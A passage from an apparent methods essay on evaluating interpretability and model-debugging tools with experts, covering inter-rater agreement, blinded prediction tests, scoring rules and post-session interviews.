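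The easiest remedy is to count shared correct picks and shared wrong picks separately, which requires no change to the sessions. Two experts with four wrong picks each would share an average of only 0.1 wrong picks if their mistakes were unrelated, whereas the highlight followers share 4.4. If a pair shares three wrong picks and the tool highlighted those images, the tool probably misled both experts. If the tool didn't highlight them, the researchers should look at the images again, because the reference set may be wrong.

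### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues measured agreement and correctness when they evaluated DECODE, their tool for checking machine-written explanations of a language model's features. The three participants had one to three years of experience in interpretability research. After a 30-minute tutorial, each had to sort all 16,384 features into five categories: features with a good explanation, features that split a concept arbitrarily with another feature, features that respond to unrelated bits of text, features whose explanation missed a pattern in the form of the words, and features whose explanation missed a pattern in the words' context.

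DECODE recommends some of the features for inspection and trains a classifier on the expert's labels to sort the rest. The three experts worked for 127, 112 and 132 minutes and assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand, or one every 40 to 55 seconds. Some of these labels were for pairs of features or intermediate steps, and the experts gave a final category by hand to 88, 85 and 106 features.

Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which is encouraging for a difficult task. These estimates are imprecise, however, because the pairs had only 16, 25 and 18 hand-labelled features in common, as the tool adapted its recommendations to each person's labels. For example, if two experts agree on 70% of 18 features and chance agreement is 40%, kappa is 0.50, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. The experts also saw the same machine-written explanations, which may have increased their agreement.

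There is some evidence that the explanations influenced the experts. One expert read the tool's summary of the explanations before looking at the texts that activated a feature. For one feature, the summary was "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation, but later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed it. This expert reversed three labels in this way. The two who looked at the texts first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the summary, which seems sensible, although three people are too few to establish that the reading order caused the reversals.

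To score correctness, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features to which at least one expert had assigned a final category by hand. One of them and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, each labelled these features independently and without seeing the experts' labels. The researcher then chose the final labels after reading the model's reasons. This took about eight hours. They acknowledge that the set reflects that researcher's interpretation of the categories and isn't an independent truth.

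They scored the labels with macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of features given that label that belong there, and recall is the share of features belonging there that received the label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A category with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.53. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. This matters because the two kinds of missed pattern made up only 16 and 11 of the 233 features.

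| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic baseline, using the tool's scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand-assigned labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single expert using the tool scored barely higher than the automatic baseline, but the two made different errors. The baseline recognised only 10 per cent of the features that respond to unrelated text and labelled most of the rest as having good explanations. The experts recognised 67 to 87 per cent of these features but missed more of the ones that did have good explanations.

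Kim and colleagues recommend pooling several experts' judgements, and the rise to 0.62 seems to support this. However, the reference set inflates the pooled score because it includes only features that at least one of the three experts labelled by hand. The pooled group therefore has a hand-assigned label for all 233 features, while a single expert has one for only 36 to 45 per cent of them and the classifier's much weaker labels for the rest. Among all 16,384 features, the group's hand-assigned labels cover 1.4 per cent. For nearly all the others, pooling would mean combining three classifiers' predictions, which the experiment did not score.

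The scores for hand-assigned labels support the same conclusion. Individual experts scored 0.60 to 0.65 on the features they had labelled themselves, so the group's 0.62 is no improvement on an individual's judgement. Over the three sessions, replacing classifier labels with hand-assigned ones added a net 158 correct labels, while majority voting added a net 9. Voting had little chance to help because only 33 features had more than one hand-assigned label.

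The set may also make the classifier look worse than it is, because DECODE recommends ambiguous features for inspection. A random sample of a few hundred of the 16,384 features would have given a fairer estimate for both the individuals and the group.

The overall totals agree much better than the evidence on single features would suggest. In the final results, each expert put between 7,123 and 7,613 features in the category for responding to unrelated text, and all three concluded that this was the main kind of failure. But for explanations that missed a pattern in the form of the words, the totals were 70, 1,187 and 820. Similar totals also don't prove that the experts picked the same features, since two people can each put 7,000 features in a category and disagree about many of them.

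### Lists of problems in free text

Researchers who test websites and software have studied this kind of disagreement for decades. They use the term "evaluator effect" for cases where people who evaluate the same product with the same method report markedly different problems. *The evaluator effect* (2003), by Hertzum and Jacobsen, reviews 11 studies of three common methods. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 per cent. The effect appeared among both novices and experienced evaluators, and for both severe and cosmetic problems.

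Even people who watch the same recordings report different problems. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. All four evaluators reported 20 per cent of these, while 46 per cent were reported by only one evaluator. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise with experienced professionals. Nine of them analysed the same moderated sessions, and each reported on average 33 per cent of the problems that the nine found together.

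These percentages aren't comparable across studies with different numbers of evaluators, because one evaluator working alone always finds 100 per cent of the group's problems, and two each find at least 50 per cent on average. The Jaccard index averaged over all pairs, which usability researchers call any-two agreement, is less affected by the number of evaluators. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* reports a median of 27 per cent across 33 such averages. Where evaluators had watched the same participants, the median was 59 per cent. If everyone listed ten problems, a pair would share about four at the first median and about seven at the second.

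It also matters who decides that two descriptions refer to the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 50 novice evaluators test for problems and then match their descriptions, individually and in teams, while ten specialists matched the same problems independently. Agreement was about 40 per cent whoever did the matching, but the individuals, teams and specialists disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same, so similar percentages can come from quite different lists of matches.

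In the heatmap study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, the agreement score depended on the matching rule. Agreement averaged 0.78 when each of one person's groups could match only one of another's, and 0.91 when a broad group such as "wing" could match several narrower ones. Both rules are reasonable, but researchers who choose between them after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. People agreed less consistently on the names of matching groups than on the groups themselves.

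Diagnostic studies face the same problem with written hypotheses. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, for example, 25 per cent of slices had three equivalent descriptions. At least two people should match the descriptions without knowing who wrote them or which tool the writer used. They should follow a written rule, such as that "camels in the desert" and "animals on sand" match only if both imply an error for a cow on a beach. Researchers can then report how often the matchers agreed.

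### When disagreement is useful

Low agreement is a problem if a company will ask only one expert, or if one expert's labels will train a classifier, as in DECODE. But it can be an advantage in a search for failures. Sauro argues that agreement may not be the goal of usability testing, because evaluators with different perspectives find more problems between them.

The same applies to the 30 real failures in the imagined pool. One expert who makes ten correct picks finds ten of them. A second, choosing independently, brings the total to 16.7 on average, and six such experts find about 27. Six experts who pick only highlighted images can find at most five in total, however many times they search.

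Disagreement between experts is useful only to the extent that their different picks are correct, so the researchers should report how many new correct instances each additional expert finds, averaged over every order in which the experts could be added.

Experts can also pick different images and still reach the same conclusion. One expert might pick ten images of camels on sand, the other might pick ten of cows on sand, and both might write that the classifier relies on the background. Their kappa would be −0.05, but they would recommend the same repair. For a planted fault like this one, agreement on the written causes is more informative than agreement on the images, provided the researchers check that the cause is right.

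## Asking experts to predict the model's behaviour blind

An expert who has worked out that a classifier relies on the background should be able to predict, before seeing the output, how it will classify an image of a cow on a beach. This blinded prediction tests the expert's belief more directly than a written explanation, because nobody has to interpret the answer.

### Three kinds of blinding

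Researchers use the word "blind" for three different arrangements.

| Who doesn't know what | Bias this removes | Possible if the interfaces look different? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert doesn't know the model's output | Finding reasons for an output after seeing it | Yes |
| The expert doesn't know which method produced the display | Trusting the new method more, or trying harder with it | No |
| The assessor doesn't know which condition a pick or description came from | Marking the new tool's results more leniently | Yes, if the assessor sees only the picks and the text |

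In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested how people judge outputs they can see. In two experiments, 349 people from a crowdsourcing site rated the correctness of a network's readings of handwritten digits on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw each reading with three similar training images as an explanation, and the others saw three unrelated digits. The explanations made wrong readings seem slightly more correct (1.82 compared with 1.62 in the first experiment, 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the second) but did not reliably change the ratings of right ones. When the network reads a 6 as a 0, the error looks more excusable next to training zeros that resemble sixes, but someone who has to predict the reading first can't excuse it in this way.

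Hiding the method works only if the displays look alike. Johnson and colleagues could hide the source of each slice because all the slices had the same layout. An expert who moves from a spreadsheet to an interactive browser will always notice the change. Researchers can give both interfaces neutral names and not say which one they built, but many experts will guess anyway.

Assessors can remain blind even then, although written answers may reveal the condition. If an expert writes "the highlighted animals are all on sand", a colleague who isn't scoring the answers should remove "highlighted" before the assessors see it.

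### Running the test

1. The expert studies the model for a fixed time, with either the tool or the baseline.
2. The expert closes the interface.
3. The researchers show new instances one at a time, without outputs or explanations, and the expert predicts what the model will do.
4. The expert states a confidence for each prediction, ideally as a probability.
5. After the last prediction, the researchers reveal the outputs.

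The expert can predict whether the model will be right or wrong, which wrong label it will give, or how its output will change if someone edits an input, for example by moving a cow from grass to sand. Researchers call predictions about new inputs forward simulation and predictions about edited ones counterfactual simulation.

If the researchers revealed each output straight away, the experts would learn from it, and their later predictions would no longer depend only on what they had learned with the tool. Memory is another difficulty. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, didn't let people look back at the examples they had studied, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Experts at work would have their notes, so it seems reasonable to allow notes in the test.

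In the imagined study, the experts predict the classifier's behaviour on 40 new images after each pool. The classifier gets 20 of these right and 20 wrong. All 12 experts see the same 40 images for a given pool.

### How displays give away the answer

Experts shouldn't see the tool's display for the instances whose outputs they have to predict, because many displays contain the answer and people can do well just by reading it. LIME, a common explanation method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one instance, and its display can include an estimate of the network's output. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies in which people saw explanations of the same instances they had to predict.

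Removing the number isn't always enough to keep predictions blind. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, noticed that heatmaps highlight very little when a network has failed to recognise an object. Anyone who saw a nearly empty heatmap for "horse" could guess that the network had missed the horse. In their study, participants saw heatmaps for example images but not for the images whose results they had to predict.

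To test whether people can interpret a heatmap, researchers have to show it for the instance people are predicting, so the heatmap must not depend on the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial data in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw a curve and predicted whether an AI classifier would put it in class A or class B, which depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heatmap marked this stretch, whose position was random, but didn't show which of the two it contained.

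### Scoring the predictions

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts "right" scores 90 per cent without having learned anything. Suppose an expert looks at 100 images, 10 of which are failures. The expert predicts failure for 8 of the 10, but also for 18 of the other 90. That makes 80 correct predictions, ten fewer than someone who always answers "right", although the expert has recognised most of the failures. Two separate rates describe this better:

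hit rate = failures the expert predicted / all failures

false-alarm rate = correct outputs the expert predicted to be failures / all correct outputs

The expert has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. Someone who always answers "right" scores zero on both. When the two rates are equal, the predictions contain no information about where the model fails.

The other solution is a balanced set, in which the model is wrong on half the instances, so an expert who always answers "right" scores only 50 per cent. Researchers should tell the experts about the balance, since people otherwise expect a model to be right most of the time. A balanced set also makes an expert's predictions of failure look more reliable than they would be in use. With the rates above, 80 per cent of the predicted failures would be real on a balanced set, but only 8 of 26, or 31 per cent, are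 real among the 100 ordinary images.

The Brier score takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of failure − outcome)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the expert's stated probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Suppose an expert predicts 65 per cent of a balanced set correctly. If the expert claims to be 90 per cent sure each time, the score is 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. If the expert claims to be 65 per cent sure, the score is 0.23. The score also depends on how often the model fails. If it fails on 10 per cent of instances, an expert who always gives a 10 per cent probability of failure scores 0.09, so the baseline is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

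Small tests can't distinguish modest skill from luck. If one expert in the imagined study predicts 26 of the 40 images correctly (65 per cent), that is barely better than guessing. A person who guessed would do at least as well about 4 per cent of the time (one-sided p = 0.04), and the 95% interval is about 50 to 78 per cent. If 12 people all guessed, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one would get 26 or more right.

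It's tempting to combine all 12 experts and treat their answers as a sample of 480. But the experts answer questions about the same 40 images, and an image that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. The effective number of answers is roughly:

effective number = 480 / (1 + 11 × r)

Here r is the correlation between two experts' success on the same image. The values in the table hold if the experts are right 65 per cent of the time overall.

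| Correlation | Effective number of answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 61 to 69% |
| 0.3 | 112 | 56 to 74% |
| 1 | 40 | 50 to 80% |

The formula also doesn't account for the correlation between answers from the same expert. Hase and Bansal handled both problems with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They resampled both the people and the items each time. In the imagined study, researchers would draw 12 experts and 40 images at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the result. They would repeat this several thousand times and use the spread of the results to get the interval.

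### Three studies from 2020

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict the behaviour of a network that recognises objects in photographs. Their 64 participants had a technical background but not necessarily any experience with machine learning. For each of 14 photographs, they predicted whether the network would report a particular object, which was a cat in half of the cases and a horse in the other half. They based each prediction on 12 similar images, six that the network had got right and six that it had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these images, and half saw the network's scores for different objects. Each correct prediction earned them 50 pence on top of their £8 payment.

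Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The scores made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither the heatmaps nor the scores changed participants' confidence.

The network correctly reported the animal in six of the 14 photographs, reported an animal that wasn't there in four, and missed the animal in the other four. Someone who answered "yes" every time would therefore have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71 per cent, and beaten the average participant in both groups. Overall, participants were correct on 79 per cent of the photographs in which the network was right, 47 per cent of those with a false report and 37 per cent of those with a missed animal. (The paper's conclusion gives 49 and 44 per cent for the two kinds of error, apparently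 for the participants with heatmaps.) Participants could therefore hardly tell when the network would report the animal, since they answered "yes" for 66 per cent of the photographs in which it did and 63 per cent of those in which it didn't.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, avoided the base-rate problem by using only failures. They told 150 online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, showed them the correct label, and asked which of five wrong labels the classifier had given. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made with three methods.

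The heatmaps made the workers less accurate. In the first experiment, they chose the correct option 73 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 81 per cent without. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63 per cent compared with 73 per cent without. It fell most for objects that the classifier had confused with similar-looking ones (from 84 to 66 per cent) and for errors caused by the background or scene (from 59 to 41 per cent, though on only 18 photographs).

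This result is worrying for heatmaps, especially since they are supposed to expose background errors. But the task was a poor test of what people knew about the classifier. Shen and Huang drew the other four options at random from about 1,000 labels, so workers could often succeed by choosing whatever looked most like the photograph. Options that resembled the photograph equally well would have made a better test.

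Hase and Bansal ran the most careful of the three experiments. They tested five explanation methods on two small networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. Ten took a second test, and the group gave 2,166 responses in total.

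In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an instance with the network's output and predicted the network's output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers balanced the forward test so that the network was wrong half the time, and the counterfactual test so that half the edits changed the output.

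Most methods made no clear difference. LIME improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case improved predictions about edited instances by 10, each with a margin of error of 9. Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses in two ways, so about one would probably be significant even if no method helped. In the forward test, participants also saw the examples a second time, which may have helped them regardless of the explanations. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown whether it did.

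An explanation may not help people predict how an edit will change the output. For one review, a method called Anchor explained the positive output by the word "bittersweet", but did not indicate what the network would do without it. The edit replaced that word with "teary". After seeing an explanation from one of the five methods, only 7 of 13 participants correctly predicted that the output would become negative.

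### Tests from 2026

Baer and colleagues tested how accurate a heatmap has to be before people can use it. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then made predictions for 20 more without it. The researchers defined the rule themselves instead of using a real model, so they could shift the heatmap away from the decisive stretch of each curve by exact amounts.

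| Overlap between the heatmap and the decisive stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

The results at 70 and 55 per cent overlap were significantly worse than at full overlap, and close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The result at 85 per cent was inconclusive. With perfect heatmaps, people tended to score either very well or close to chance, so the 69 per cent result for that group doesn't describe a typical participant. Of the 51 people in the group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. A study of 12 experts should therefore report every expert's score, since a tool might help four of them a great deal and the rest not at all.

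Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the counterfactual test on a language model. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, for example one about "some birds" instead of "all birds". They also rated their confidence and gave a reason. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, since it is easy to give one's own answer by mistake when the question is factual.

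Participants predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer. This is more encouraging than the results from 2020, although an explanation in words may help simply by revealing the model's beliefs about the topic. Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and report that these substitutes often repeat the model's first answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, also from 2026, points out that they can bypass the explanation. Human predictors may also repeat the first answer, but this gains them nothing if half of the edits change the answer, as in Hase and Bansal's test.

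### How much the material matters

The choice of instances can matter more than the number of participants. In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment with two datasets, one of German credit records and one of released prisoners who might reoffend. Online participants each judged 20 cases from one of the datasets. Each dataset had six groups of about 30 people. One group had no AI help, one saw a model's prediction, and four saw the prediction with different kinds of explanation.

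Average accuracy across the conditions ranged from 50 to 76 per cent with the credit records, but only from 53 to 58 per cent with the prisoners. Ma and colleagues calculated that a new study would need 154 participants for the credit records and 22,395 for the prisoners to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting differences like these.

These numbers don't transfer to blinded prediction, because the participants saw the model's output and were trying to judge the cases correctly. Ma and colleagues also warn against using them directly to plan other studies. But the comparison shows that researchers can't choose a sample size without first trying out their material. With only 12 experts, an unsuitable set of images will make the study useless.

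Alqaraawi and colleagues found in pilot sessions that people could easily predict the network's output when its score for an object was high, but could hardly predict it when the score was close to the cut-off for reporting the object. They therefore used photographs with scores in between. Other researchers can do the same, provided they don't select the images on which the tool helped most in the pilot.

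### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Hase and Bansal consider prediction especially useful because it indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Prediction is better evidence of understanding than asking people whether they understand. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 40 per cent of the group with 70 per cent overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but the group's predictions were hardly better than guesses. Hase and Bansal also found no sign that people predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

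However, people can predict well for the wrong reason. Baer and colleagues asked their participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted at least 16 curves correctly with perfect heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have recognised the pattern but been unable to put it into words, because abstract curves are hard to describe.

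The reverse also happens. Among participants whose heatmaps overlapped by 85 per cent, 17 described the right pattern, but only 8 of those 17 predicted at least 16 curves correctly. An expert may know that sand pushes a classifier towards "camel" and still not know whether the sand will outweigh the shape of a cow. Alqaraawi and colleagues similarly note that heatmaps don't show how much the network's score would change if a feature were missing.

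The imagined study can reduce this ambiguity by including images for which different explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose one expert correctly thinks that the classifier associates sand with camels, while another wrongly thinks that it fails whenever an animal is in an unusual place.

| New images | Classifier | Expert who blames sand | Expert who blames unusual places |
|---|---|---|---|
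| 10 camels on sand | Right | Predicts right | Predicts right |
| 10 cows on sand | Wrong | Predicts wrong | Predicts wrong |
| 10 camels on grass | Wrong | Predicts wrong | Predicts wrong |
| 10 cows in snow | Right | Predicts right | Predicts wrong |

The expert who blames unusual places gets 30 of the 40 right, a score that someone guessing would reach about once in 900 attempts. Only the cows in snow show that this explanation is wrong. If the researchers had used cows on grass instead, both experts would have had perfect scores. Asking which wrong label the classifier will give also helps to distinguish the two explanations, because the expert who blames sand will answer "camel" for the cows on sand, while the other has no reason to choose any particular label.

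The difference matters if the expert has to repair the classifier, because the theory about unusual places would lead them to waste time collecting pictures of cows in snow. An expert who only has to decide which outputs a person should check can manage quite well with that theory.

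## Interviewing the experts afterwards

An expert who picks an image of a cow on a beach may have worked out that the classifier depends on sand, or may only have noticed that "camel" was the wrong label, and the pick counts as correct either way. Blinded predictions can distinguish these cases, but only for explanations the researchers thought of when they chose the images. In an interview, experts can describe beliefs that nobody expected, such as that the classifier struggles with animals facing left.

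Interviews can also explain why an expert left something out. The log may show that an expert enlarged an image of a camel on sand for twelve seconds and then moved on, but not whether the expert never thought about the sand or thought about it and decided it didn't matter.

Times and scores also don't measure whether a tool would fit into an expert's working week. Yuan and colleagues learned from their interviews that acting on a suspected cause often means asking other teams for new data or annotations, which may not help. One engineer had looked at pictures of burgers that a food detector handled badly and found other dishes in the background of every one, but couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. A tool that only found more of these pictures would not have solved the problem.

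Experts don't always describe their own reasoning accurately, because people who have to justify a choice can come up with a sensible reason that played no part in it. Researchers should treat an interview as evidence of what experts believe, and compare what experts say they did with the log and the screen recording.

### Running the interview

In the imagined study, the interview takes about 40 minutes and comes after both pools and both prediction tests. If the researchers discussed the first pool earlier, the expert would learn what interests them and might search the second pool differently. But the expert's memory of the first pool will have faded by the interview, so the interviewer replays the screen recording.

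There isn't enough time to discuss all 20 picks, so a colleague uses the log to choose three images from each pool: a correct pick, a wrong pick, and an image that the expert studied for a long time but didn't pick. For the pool with highlights, the third should be a highlighted image if possible. With 12 experts, this gives 72 explanations. The interviewer doesn't know which picks are correct, so can't reveal the wrong ones by asking for more justification of them.

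For each image, the interviewer plays back the 30 seconds before the expert's decision and asks what the expert was thinking. A question such as "Why didn't you look at the background?" would reveal the planted fault and sound like an accusation.

The interviewer asks for general opinions later, because someone who has just called the highlights excellent will be reluctant to describe a pick where the highlights were useless. The interviewer also asks every expert for a case in which the tool misled them, since many people find it easier to criticise a tool when asked to. If an expert can't think of a case, the interviewer should accept this, because pressing for one may produce an invented complaint.

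The interviewer waits until the end to tell experts which of their picks were wrong, because once they know, they will start to revise their reasons for those picks and may become defensive about the others. The researchers also hold back the outputs from the prediction tests until then, for the same reason.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Replay (15 minutes) | What were you thinking here? What made you pick this image, or leave it out? |
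| Cause (5 minutes) | What do you think goes wrong in this model? What did you see that made you think so? What result would change your mind? |
| Omissions (3 minutes) | Which images did you skip or look at only briefly, and why? |
| Tool (7 minutes) | How do you think the tool chose what to highlight? When did a highlight help you? When did one lead you in the wrong direction? |
| Work (5 minutes) | Think of the last model you debugged. When would you have opened this tool, and what would you have had to prepare first? |
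| Wrong picks (5 minutes) | Changing the background didn't change the classifier's answer here. What could have helped you to see that? |

### Convincing explanations

Experts' answers about causes are the easiest to over-interpret, because experts can explain a failure fluently and still be wrong. Singla and colleagues' interviews with 14 practitioners at Microsoft illustrate this. Their tool, Barlow, uses a second network to extract visual features from images, such as a dog collar or the buckle on a purse, and then builds a small decision tree that uses these features to separate the model's failures from its successes.

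The researchers recruited people with experience of machine learning for images and asked them to imagine their team was about to deploy the model. For each of two groups of images, participants described what a feature represented, said whether the model should rely on it, and proposed ways to reduce the errors. One participant thought a feature detected hair and that the model should not use it to recognise seat belts. Another suspected the model recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background.

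The four participants who could describe only one of the two groups explained what had gone wrong with the other. In some cases, a feature combined two concepts, such as sky and wires. They also wanted more than five example images. These explanations are useful to the tool's developers, who could not have learned this from the success rate alone.

However, the first group always came from a set of five that online workers had found easy to describe, and only the second was chosen at random. If all four difficulties arose with the second group, the success rate on randomly chosen groups was 10 out of 14 (95% interval: about 45% to 88%).

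The interviews show that practitioners could use Barlow's displays to form hypotheses and plan repairs. Singla and colleagues didn't test the hypotheses or carry out the repairs. They also had no baseline condition, so the practitioners might have had equally good ideas after looking through a folder of errors. When Johnson and colleagues later checked students' hypotheses about other slices, only about half were correct. Some of the practitioners did include a check in their proposals. One practitioner wanted to find out whether most tiger cats in the training data had a green background before adding more varied photographs.

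### The wish to please

Singla and colleagues had participants complete the final questionnaire in private. This was a sensible precaution, because people tend to praise a tool when they think the interviewer made it.

*“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan et al., 2012) measured this tendency in 450 short interviews in Bangalore with auto rickshaw drivers and male students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same music video on two identical phones and said that one of them used her new video player. She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

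Of 200 participants comparing two identical phones, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The interviewer's phone was therefore 2.5 times as popular. The bias was strongest when a foreign interviewer questioned drivers through a translator, with 35 choosing her phone and 7 the other. Students are more like deep-learning experts than drivers are, and 49 of them chose the interviewer's phone while 25 chose the other, about two to one.

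In a second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. Only 1 of 50 students preferred the worse video when the interviewer had no connection with either. When she said the worse video used her player, 10 of 50 did. Among drivers, the number rose from 4 of 50 to 27 of 50 with the foreign interviewer.

Most students still chose the better video, so a large difference between two tools would probably show up despite this bias, but a small one might not. If each expert had a two-in-three chance of preferring the interviewer's tool when it was no better than the alternative, four out of four would prefer it 20 per cent of the time. That makes unanimous preferences like those in the study of *HiBug2* less impressive. The odds may differ for experts, who have spent much longer with a tool and may enjoy finding fault with it. But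 many are also colleagues of its developers, or hope to be, which could strengthen the bias.

The most important remedy is an interviewer who didn't build the tool and says so at the start. Comparing the tool with a serious alternative and presenting the two as equals also helps, because experts can then praise either without offending anyone. The imagined study compares the tool only with the same browser without highlights, which isn't a serious alternative, so the experts' stated preference should count for little.

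The interviewer should also avoid calling a tool new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) report that labelling a device "new" affected people's preferences and interpretations more than their performance. Performance also improved slightly, with 9.7 per cent fewer misses with the "new" mouse.

Questions about events are less likely to get merely polite answers than questions about opinions. Dell and colleagues take this suggestion from a study of health centres in Indonesia, where patients were reluctant to criticise the service to government staff. An expert may say "I'd definitely use this" out of politeness, but this is harder to do when describing the last model they debugged and the point at which the tool would have been useful.

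### Too much trust in the tool

Experts can also trust what a tool shows them too much, even when they have no wish to please anyone. The *Faulty or Ready?* team saw this in an earlier study, *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022). They built an interface with several kinds of explanation and watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. Six of them had developed at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years' experience of developing such models, and seven had more.

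The practitioners had to decide whether a classifier of ten bird species was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults in it. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no picture of another species did. The practitioners thought aloud while they worked and said how they would correct each fault they found. The session ended with an interview and a questionnaire.

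On average, the participants identified 3.5 faults and suitable corrections for them. Their comments help to explain what they missed. Most concentrated on visible errors and didn't consider that a correct answer might depend on the wrong feature until the researchers prompted them. One participant decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures of other species that seemed to confirm this, and never worked out which colours and species were the problem. Some assumed that any feature a heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be sound, so different features highlighted in misclassified pictures must be unsound. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this.

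Few participants questioned the explanations themselves. Only two asked how the interface computed its heatmaps, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise. The interface also summarised which features the classifier used, based on labels that online workers had given to the highlighted regions. Only four questioned whether a label such as "cactus" described what the classifier had responded to, which could instead have been a colour or texture.

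In the bird study, participants glanced at an explanation and accepted it because it seemed to support what they already thought. Balayn and colleagues relate this to what Kaur and colleagues (2020) call misuse of explanations in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a paper on how data scientists use interpretability tools.

It isn't clear how much the explanations helped, because nobody worked on the same classifier without them. The researchers also raised four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely, which probably increased the number of faults they found. The faults suited an interface that displays features, and nobody tested whether the proposed corrections would work. Three very experienced participants identified fewer than two faults each, and the researchers left them out of the charts because their idea of debugging didn't match the interface. One of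 the three was interested only in failures that the interface didn't cover. A company considering such a tool should take these three seriously, because its own senior engineers may react the same way.

In the imagined study, researchers can compare the interview with the log to check whether an expert trusted the highlights too much. Suppose an expert says that the highlights were only a starting point, but nine of their ten picks were highlighted images. Only five of the 15 highlighted images are real failures, so at least four of those picks must be wrong. The researchers can then check the recording to see whether the expert examined these images or accepted them without examining them.

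### From recordings to themes

Twelve 40-minute interviews produce eight hours of recordings, or roughly 70,000 words. Software can transcribe them, but someone should check the transcripts against the recordings, because an error such as "stand" for "sand" could remove the most important word in an answer.

The researchers then label passages with short descriptions called codes. If an expert says "I saw three on sand, so I went looking for more", a researcher might use the codes "noticed background" and "looked for similar cases". The researchers then group related codes into themes. For example, "accepted highlight without checking" and "stopped after first explanation" could both belong to a theme about ending the search too early.

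Researchers can write codes in advance, develop them from the transcripts, or do both. Labarta and colleagues conducted interviews about activation steering, which means turning a model's internal components up or down. They had a language model suggest the first codes from the transcripts and research questions, then compared these with the transcripts, merged or discarded some, and applied the final 22 codes themselves. Using a model to suggest codes saves time, but it may miss an unusual remark, and researchers who start from its list may miss it too. It is safer for at least one person to read several transcripts before seeing any suggestions.

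Reviewers often expect two people to code the transcripts and calculate how well they agree. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) found that only about one in nine qualitative papers at two human-computer interaction conferences reported this agreement. They don't consider the omission a fault in itself, because whether a study needs the figure depends on what the researchers want to claim.

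| Use of the codes | Is an agreement figure needed? |
|---|---|
| Developing ideas and themes through discussion | No, because differences in interpretation can be valuable |
| Recording simple facts, such as whether an expert used the pause button | No, one coder is enough |
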